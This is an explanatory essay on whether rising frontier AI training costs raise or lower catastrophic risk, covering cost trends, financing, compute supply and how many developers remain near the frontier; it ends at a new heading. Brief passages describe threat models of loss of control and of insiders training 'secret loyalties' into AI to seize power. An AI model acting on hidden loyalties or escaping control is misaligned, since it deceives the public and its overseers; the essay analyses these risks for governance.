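# Does the rising cost of training AI reduce or increase catastrophic risk?

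## What the question means and how the two arguments run

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models spend more on training them every year, and few organisations can match that spending. Researchers disagree about whether this raises or lowers catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or a lasting seizure of power. If only a handful of companies and governments can build the strongest models, it may be easier for them to agree on safety rules and for outsiders to monitor them. But that handful would also hold a great deal of power, and much of the world would depend on the same few models.

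Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) mention both arguments in the discussion at the end of *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They write that having few key players "could make it easier for them to coordinate on responsible AI development", but that it also "raises concerns about a lack of public oversight". The study measured training costs and did not test either claim.

### Training and compute

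A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a language model, developers start with random weights, have the network predict what comes next in a text, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights so that its predictions gradually improve. This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers.

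Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 190 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running without interruption would need about a week.

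Developers use more compute to train larger networks, which can hold finer patterns, and to train them on more text, which gives them more to learn from. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With release period and developer held constant, ten times the compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69. Among the top scorers, they attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. Across the whole sample, compute explained only about a third of the variation, and much of the rest came from peculiarities of individual models. Compute is therefore a weak guide to which of two ordinary models is better, though reaching the top scores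 takes a lot of it.

Those data stop in early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that more of the gains since then have come from post-training and from letting models work longer on each answer, both of which also use compute, but after pre-training.

The frontier is the highest level of ability that any model has reached. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or very near that level, and a follower is one that reaches it after a delay. Some developers publish the weights of their trained models. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models without paying for their training, and the developer cannot take them back.

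### Three things people call "rising cost"

People who say that AI training is getting more expensive may mean the price of compute, the cost of training the best model, or the cost of reaching a given level of ability.

The price of a unit of compute has mostly fallen, though chips themselves have become more expensive. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sold its flagship for $5,700 in 2016 and a later one, the H100, for $34,000 in 2022. But a dollar spent on the H100 bought seventeen times as much computation, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Rental prices have moved less steadily. One-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Short-term rents for the newer B200 were 28 per cent higher in November 2026 than in May, according to Silicon Data figures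 carried in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a glut. A developer that rents chips can therefore face a year of higher prices without the long-term decline in the price of compute having reversed.

Frontier cost is what it takes to train the most capable model of the day, and this is the one that is plainly going up, by about 3.5 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. There is no contradiction with cheaper compute. Spending is price times quantity, so if the price halves and developers buy eight times as much, the bill quadruples. (Many published figures cover only the final-run cost: the single training run that produced the released model, without the experiments and staff behind it.)

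Fixed-capability cost is the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, such as that of the best model of 2023. It has been falling because chips are improving and so is algorithmic efficiency, the ability a method yields from a given amount of compute. The same improvements also advance the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how a better method lets a developer with a modest budget reach a level that was previously out of its range, and lets a rich developer reach a level nobody had reached before.

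### One model in two worlds

Suppose two worlds have the same engineers and the same laws, but training the same very capable model costs $1 million in one and $100 billion in the other.

If the model is cheap to train, a university department, a mid-sized firm or a well-funded criminal gang can build it. No regulator could list everyone who has done so. An agreement to hold back would need thousands of signatures, and one defector might spoil it. On the other hand, owning the model gives nobody much power over others, since rivals can have one too. If one version has a hidden fault, versions that other people trained separately may not have it.

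If training were very expensive, only a few enormous companies and states could afford to build advanced AI. Their leaders would be few enough to negotiate together, and inspectors would know which buildings to visit. Everyone else would rent the builders' models, along with any hidden faults, and would have no comparable model to use if the owners turned theirs against them.

Which world is safer depends on the type of disaster and on what happens after training. If a developer in the expensive world publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the 100 billion dollar cost of training no longer keeps anyone out. Running a finished model is cheap compared with training it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the same survey, contrasts the large upfront investment with the small cost of each query.

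The thought experiment keeps the model the same and varies its price, so it is about fixed-capability cost. In reality, any given model becomes cheaper to train over time, while new, more capable and expensive models keep appearing.

### Four routes to catastrophe

AI safety researchers have focused most on loss of control as a route to catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A developer could accidentally cause this by building a system whose aims differ from those intended and releasing it before anyone noticed.

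Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a model good enough to help. Biological and chemical weapons are the standard example. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

A small group might also use AI to take power and keep it. The research organisation Forethought discusses this at length in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it describes as a rough note. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) One worry in the note is "secret loyalties", where insiders train a system to serve them while everyone else believes it serves the public. A group that controls a far superior AI may need fewer willing soldiers and officials than past usurpers did.

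The remaining route is the failure of widely shared systems. If hospitals, banks and power grids all come to run on two or three models, a flaw in one model, or a trick that gets past its safeguards, would reach a large share of its users on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "systemic risks" with another meaning, which covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

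### The two arguments, step by step

The case that rising cost lowers catastrophic risk runs like this:

1. Frontier cost rises.
2. As it rises, fewer developers can stay at the frontier.
3. Fewer developers race each other less, so each can spend more time on safety.
4. Fewer developers can agree on limits more easily.
5. Outsiders can watch a few large developers more easily than many small ones.
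6. Less racing, easier agreement and closer watching make catastrophe less likely.

Forethought's basic reasoning about racing is that a project with rivals has an incentive to beat them, which may be strong enough to make it neglect safety. Cottier and colleagues mention the premise about agreement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls frontier development "relatively legible to the law", since so few firms do it that a government could follow their work without first greatly expanding its own capacity. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are independent, so someone who thinks that companies will race regardless can still believe that inspectors would have an easier job.

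A more modest version of the argument requires only that high costs keep the field small for a time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window", a period when large organisations' models are well ahead of those available to everyone. Trusted organisations could use this period to gain experience and work out safety procedures before equally capable models are widely available.

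The case that rising cost raises catastrophic risk starts in the same place:

1. Frontier cost rises.
2. As it rises, fewer developers can stay at the frontier.
3. With few developers, most of the world relies on few models, so one fault can strike in many places at once.
4. The people who run those developers hold capabilities that nobody else can match or check.
5. Shared faults and unchecked power make catastrophe more likely.

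The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes part of this argument. It says that high training costs favour a few companies, which will then probably dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI is built and used. The economist Anton Korinek and a co-author go further, describing how market concentration could turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power" as AI systems become more transformative. Forethought adds that losing competitors also means losing the outsiders who had both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

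This argument does not assume that AI leaders have bad intentions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of today's laboratories are thoughtful people but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system". The LessWrong essay *the main impact from automated ai production concentration* similarly argues that individuals and small groups may be easier to corrupt or coerce than large teams, and more prone to rashness. On that view, even a wise leader is a single point of failure, and the power of such a position attracts people who would fight for it.

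Both arguments share their first two premises, so both fail at step 2 if rising cost does not reduce the number of frontier developers. If it does, the two arguments are logically compatible. Having fewer developers might make an accidental loss of control less likely and a coup more likely at the same time, and the disagreement would then be about which change is larger.

The effect of having fewer frontier developers depends on how many remain, though. Going from thirty to five leaves plenty of rivalry, but going from two to one ends it and also removes the last outsider able to check the winner's work. Forethought's note is about that extreme case, a single Western project that governments might create on purpose, so its reasoning only partly applies to a field where high costs have reduced the number of developers but left several.

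It matters just as much which models only a few developers can build. Frontier cost determines how many can build the best model of the day. A would-be poisoner needs only a model that is good enough, and the number of groups able to train one depends on fixed-capability cost, which is falling. For a would-be dictator, a model's absolute capability matters less than its lead over everyone else's models. A model that could overpower a country with nothing comparable may be of little use against a country whose own models are six months behind.

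## How fast frontier training costs are rising, and whether that slows AI

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of hardware. Cottier and colleagues did this for 41 models, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. Their data stop at the end of 2023, so the study is dated, but it still shows how much the estimates depend on which costs are counted.

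Their preferred method counts the value that hardware loses during a training run, plus electricity. Chips lose roughly 30 per cent of their value each year as better ones appear, so a run that occupies a $100 million cluster for a tenth of a year costs about $3 million before electricity. Another method multiplies the hours of chip time by the going rental price. Its totals are about twice as high, and probably too high, since most developers own their chips or rent them on private terms. For four models, including Google's Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), they also included the cost of experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay.

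By the first method, costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices gave a factor of 2.5, so the choice of method barely affects the growth rate. Whether the data include models trained on Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, matters more. Google had never sold these chips, and the researchers had to estimate their cost. Without the models Google trained on them, the growth factor is about 3 a year.

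The accounting method matters much more for the size of the bill. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Hardware use over the model's whole development cost about $90 million, excluding salaries, and buying the chips outright would have cost $800 million. Across the four models, staff pay (including shares) made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. Quoting $40 million as the cost of entry assumes that the entrant already has a cluster or can rent one.

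Cottier and colleagues then projected that the cost of a frontier training run, starting from $40 million in March 2023 and growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already spoken of single runs costing close to $1 billion in 2024. Outsiders will find it hard to check which run reached $1 billion first, because there has been little public data on the compute behind closed models since early 2025.

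### The trend in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimated in its November 2026 update that frontier training compute was growing by a factor of 5 a year. For the top five models, it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. AI chip performance per dollar has also grown, by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, spending has to grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, a year. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 for training cost. An exact match would be a coincidence, since the compute series starts in 2020 and the chip series in 2023. Cottier and colleagues assumed slower chip improvement, a factor of about 1.38 a year, which gives 3.6.

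Costs that grow 2.4 times a year multiply by 80 over five years, while costs that grow 3.5 times a year multiply by more than 500. Growth is also uneven from year to year. Chip performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

By the same arithmetic, better chips account for about a quarter of the yearly fivefold increase in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending by developers accounts for the rest.

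### The bill beyond the final run

A company's compute spending covers much more than final training runs, including experiments, models that are never released, and inference (answering users' queries). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the later rate, it would spend its 2023 total in about four days. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

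Those rates also rise with sales, so they don't measure the growth of final-run cost alone. For 2025, Epoch AI split Anthropic's expenses of about $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve users, and the remainder for staff and everything else. These figures are approximate because they come from press reports of company projections made near the end of the year. Research and training therefore took about 60 per cent of compute spending, and an unknown share of that went on runs that produced a released model.

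OpenAI's plans are on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before, and internal forecasts have it reaching the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so ten more would cost about $380 billion. OpenAI does not have that much cash on hand, but it doesn't need it as long as someone else builds the data centres and rents them out.

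### Whether the money will run out

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, almost none of which Anthropic borrowed in its own name.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover most of the remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Investors in the other $4.5 billion have no such promise and are repaid last, yet accepted 8.5 per cent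 interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected portion. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google backs the rent payments on them.

The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's deals alone are narrow evidence for this, but they are a fairly hard test because investors committed much of the money before the company's revenue took off. The guarantees from Broadcom and Google deserve more suspicion, because both profit from Anthropic's purchases and a bad year for AI would hurt all three companies at once.

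Anthropic's financial position has improved a good deal since then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus for the company's share sale and counts $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, worth $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The cash and new shares together would cover about a quarter of the commitments, and future customers have to pay for the rest.

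*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better AI. As long as this loop continues, the rising cost of training partly pays for itself.

The strain is easier to see at the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts spending at nearly three times the level of two years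 earlier.

In June, Epoch AI compared this spending with the cash that the same four companies and Oracle earn from their operations. Spending was growing about 70 per cent a year and cash 23 per cent, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. It did so at about that time. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports that after capital spending Amazon was $33.5 billion short for the quarter, Google's parent Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together, the four were about $26 billion short. A European fine of $5.2 billion and a build-up of unsold chips made Alphabet's quarter look worse than its underlying business, but S&P Global Ratings does not expect the big spenders' cash flow to recover until 2029.

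A company can be short of cash for a quarter without being close to broke. All these companies were profitable, and Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But investors gain more say over spending when a company needs to borrow, because it can no longer ignore them for a while as it could when it spent out of earnings. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent in a day after its results. Microsoft cut its plans for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes that to late deliveries of data-centre capacity. As of late 2026, construction delays had held up at least one of the big spenders, but a shortage of money had not visibly stopped any of them.

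A harder limit, further out, is the world's total supply of AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been rising. Suppose they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world builds data centres. To keep quadrupling their compute, worldwide AI investment would have to more than double every year from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion, which is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Epoch AI also says on its trend page that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". That is compatible with this limit for a few years, while the two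 companies can still increase their share.

### Whether a rising cost buys time

Many people conclude that AI must slow down because training costs more every year. They reason that each step in ability takes several times the compute of the last, so the next step will eventually be unaffordable, which will give safety researchers and lawmakers time to catch up.

This argument confuses a high price with high spending. A high price slows progress because the same budget buys less compute, but the 3.5 in Epoch AI's figures measures spending, which produces progress. Frontier training costs have risen because developers keep deciding that the next model is worth the money. On its own, this growth in spending is evidence of acceleration.

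Price rises have little effect at current rates of compute growth. Chip rents rose almost 40 per cent over the winter of 2025 to 2026, so a fixed budget bought 29 per cent less compute. But a developer whose compute is growing fivefold a year makes up that loss in about eleven weeks.

If spending stopped growing altogether, the effect would be much larger. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips improve, and a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of seventeen months. But algorithms would still improve. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the compute needed for a given result in pre-training was shrinking about threefold each year. With both raw compute and algorithms improving, a developer's effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better methods) has been growing about 15 times a year. With flat budgets, it would grow about 4.5 times a year. If ability rises with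 the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at roughly 55 per cent of its old pace. This crude estimate overstates algorithmic progress by assuming that researchers would find improvements just as fast without more compute for experiments. Flat budgets would therefore cut the pace by something like half, or a bit more, but would not stop progress.

Epoch AI argued that better algorithms give rich developers a reason to do bigger training runs, because a more efficient method makes a huge run more rewarding. Compute spending rose more than a thousandfold during the years in which algorithms improved fastest. In early 2025, many commentators expected developers to start spending less, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model, V3, with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Nothing since then suggests that DeepSeek broke the pattern.

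The same essay offers a precedent for how the rise in training costs might end. Spending on computers grew to about 1 per cent of the American economy by 2000, then its share fell after the dot-com crash. Computers kept improving, but most buyers already had what they needed. If demand for better AI models weakens in the same way, frontier training costs will level off and much of the progress will slow too. The essay argues that this is unlikely to happen soon, because AI that can do most remote work would open a far larger market than personal computers did.

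### Unused compute and the fear of a later jump

A common objection to slowing AI is that chips keep accumulating in the meantime, creating what is usually called a compute overhang. If high costs held back training for a few years, whoever resumed it could use all of those chips at once, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. A jump could be worse for safety because nobody would get to study the models in between.

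Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if investment stayed flat, the stock of compute would keep growing for years. Compute can also move between companies quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Its rival xAI had built Colossus 1 with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

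But a pile-up requires people to buy chips and not train on them, and a shortage of money gives them little reason to do that. A developer that can't afford a larger run can't afford the chips for it either. It also keeps training at the size it can afford, so new methods go into new models as they arrive and don't accumulate.

Suppose a developer's training budget stays flat for two years while chips improve enough that the same money buys 2.2 times the compute. On the old trend, the developer would have had 25 times its starting compute by then. Even if it saved the whole improvement for one run at the end, the jump would equal only about six months of growth on the old trend. To return to the trend in a single run, it would need eleven times its old budget and a seller with that many chips available.

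If a law banned large training runs but not chip sales, companies would still have strong reason to buy chips to serve their users, and those chips would be available for training when the ban ended. The objection is therefore serious against such a ban, but much weaker against a slowdown caused by rising costs.

### How far algorithms, and AI itself, can replace compute

All of this assumes that compute stays necessary. If better methods could replace it, expensive chips would not slow anyone down for long.

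In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson and colleagues (2025) sorted past algorithmic advances by whether they help at any size or only in large models, then tested several on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson concludes that the biggest gains go to those who can already afford big experiments. Even DeepSeek's V3 relied mostly on methods that work best at scale, though it needed 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1.

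The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The test model had only 165 million parameters, the team left out post-training, and nearly all the large gains that depended on scale came from the transformer and its descendants, which is close to a sample of one. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms kept improving even as fewer organisations did runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get. That reply seems right, though limited, and it means that the cost remains but falls on the experiments instead of the final run.

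AI could change this by doing the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this already meets Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much.

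The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence.

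Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. It credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded less sure. The News International reported that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

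Part of the disagreement may come from which tasks people measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR, including on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful when the models had to design new evaluations. The models did much better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. An AI that writes experiments quickly but can't tell which ones are worth running will use a lot of compute.

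*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that labour and compute are each worth less without the other, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that counting this added compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The exponents are assumptions, but if the model is roughly right, a developer with AI researchers but no money for more experiments would get only part of the speed-up, and one with both would have a new reason to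 spend more on compute.

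## Whether rising cost leaves fewer frontier developers

Both arguments assume that fewer developers can stay at the frontier as training costs rise. The last few years don't fit that assumption well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had anything close, and the model stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, for about a year. Over the next three years, the cost of a frontier training run rose by a factor of about 14 at the growth rate Cottier and colleagues estimated, or 43 at Epoch AI's more recent rate. Yet Epoch AI found that, by the middle of 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months.

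Shorter leads don't prove that there are more developers, since two companies could take turns in the lead. Counting frontier developers requires deciding what "at or very near" the frontier means. The definition could depend on how much compute a developer has, how well its best model scores, or how many months it trails the leader, and these measures give very different counts.

### Counting by compute, by score and by months

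Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. The top four were within a factor of two of each other. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have had much less compute than OpenAI or much more.

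Together the five companies had about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. That estimate assumes that new chips take three months to install. If they take six, the world total drops to 12 million and the five companies' share rises to about half. With a three-month delay, the remaining chips could have equipped eight more companies of Anthropic's size. But a new frontier developer would have had to outbid whoever was already using them.

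The developer that uses the most compute doesn't always have the best model, though. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher.

Test scores can make the frontier look more crowded. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes are turned into ratings like those of chess players. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's. By March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, four companies were within 25 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the top model to the fourth about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's model over Google's in 2023.

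The count of four depends on the 25-point cut-off. Including companies within 55 points of Anthropic would add three Chinese developers, ByteDance, Z.ai and Alibaba, for a total of seven. Including those within 90 points would also add DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, for a total of nine.

Arena probably makes the field look closer than it is. Most voters ask fairly ordinary questions, which good and excellent models answer similarly. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise a model's rating by adapting it to the leaderboard.

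Harder tests spread the companies out. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, adding difficult programming and science tasks and keeping more of the questions private. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 46. It was 12 points behind the leader, whereas the best open-weight model had been only 3 points behind on the previous version of the index. (Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and no model with published weights scored above 32.)

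It's unclear how far Google fell back during 2026, if at all. In January, The Decoder reported that it was within two points of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that was on an older set of tests. Some of the change since then may come from the different questions.

Measuring how far behind a developer is in months avoids having to decide how large a gap in points matters. A developer's lag is the time since anyone first released a model that scored at least as high as that developer's best. The table shows each developer's lag beside the other two measures, using the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data up to mid-June 2026.

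| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Arena rating, March 2026 | Months behind, mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1,481 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 1,503 | 2 |
| Google | 1.6 | 1,494 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 1,335 | 6 |
| Alibaba | no estimate | 1,449 | 7 |
| Moonshot | no estimate | no figure | 7 |
| Z.ai | no estimate | 1,454 | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 1,495 | 10 |
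| DeepSeek | no estimate | 1,424 | 10 |

Two developers were within three months of the top, and seven were within about seven months. The measures can rank the same developer very differently. SpaceXAI was second on Arena, last of the five by compute, and tied with DeepSeek for last by months behind the top.

These lags are approximate. The confidence interval on the score of Meta's Muse Spark, for example, is wide enough that the model could be level with the leader or well over six months behind. A developer's lag also grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. Muse Spark was about four months behind when it came out in April, and six by June. The lags also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best model private is further ahead than it looks.

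### Who gained ground and who lost it in 2026

Meta fell behind most obviously, but cost can't have been the main reason, because it had the chips and the money. In March its best Arena rating was 168 points below Anthropic's, although Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented. By then its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also offered top researchers enormous pay and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI.

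With this spending, Meta partly caught back up to the leading developers. By October, its Muse Wonder Full had the highest score on the professional documents test, one of nine in the Artificial Analysis index. The standard Muse Wonder was still well behind in November, scoring 44 on the whole index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

It is less clear whether SpaceXAI has given up on the frontier. At the end of 2025, it had roughly half of its compute in Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic now rents. On the figures for that date, moving those chips to Anthropic takes Anthropic's compute from about twice SpaceXAI's to almost five times as much. The full rent could exceed what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. But Epoch AI reports that SpaceXAI wants to expand its second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice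 the company's total compute at the end of 2025.

Deals like this could raise or lower the number of developers. A company with good data centres and disappointing models can stop competing and rent the data centres to its rivals, which lets the leaders use its chips without buying the company. But the option of renting them out also makes entry less risky, because investors who pay for a data centre and end up with a mediocre model can recover some of their money as long as compute is scarce.

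Moonshot gained the most ground among the smaller companies. In July it announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that was by far the largest with open weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to choose benchmarks that favor their own models, but Artificial Analysis also scored K3 near the top that month, at 57 against 61 for the leader.

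Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the programming tasks behind the sharp rise in Anthropic's revenue. They didn't think this was true of DeepSeek's R1, which drew much more attention in January 2025. The Chinese companies are doing this with far less income, as China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

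Newer laboratories in America and Europe have found it harder. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. That is more than 25 times the cost of GPT-4's final training run, but would cover only about ten days of Anthropic's spending on compute at its third-quarter rate. According to FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, Ineffable, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs had not released any models by October. Thinking Machines had released two, but the better one scored 26 on a version of the Artificial Analysis index where the top five models scored 54 to 58.

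Cost may not be the whole explanation. Several of these laboratories are only a year or two old, and AMI is pursuing an approach other than large language models, so it isn't trying to get the top scores on the same tests.

Other companies have entered the market with models slightly behind the frontier. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. Neither company is a frontier developer, but both can still afford to train large models.

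### Why economists expected few leaders

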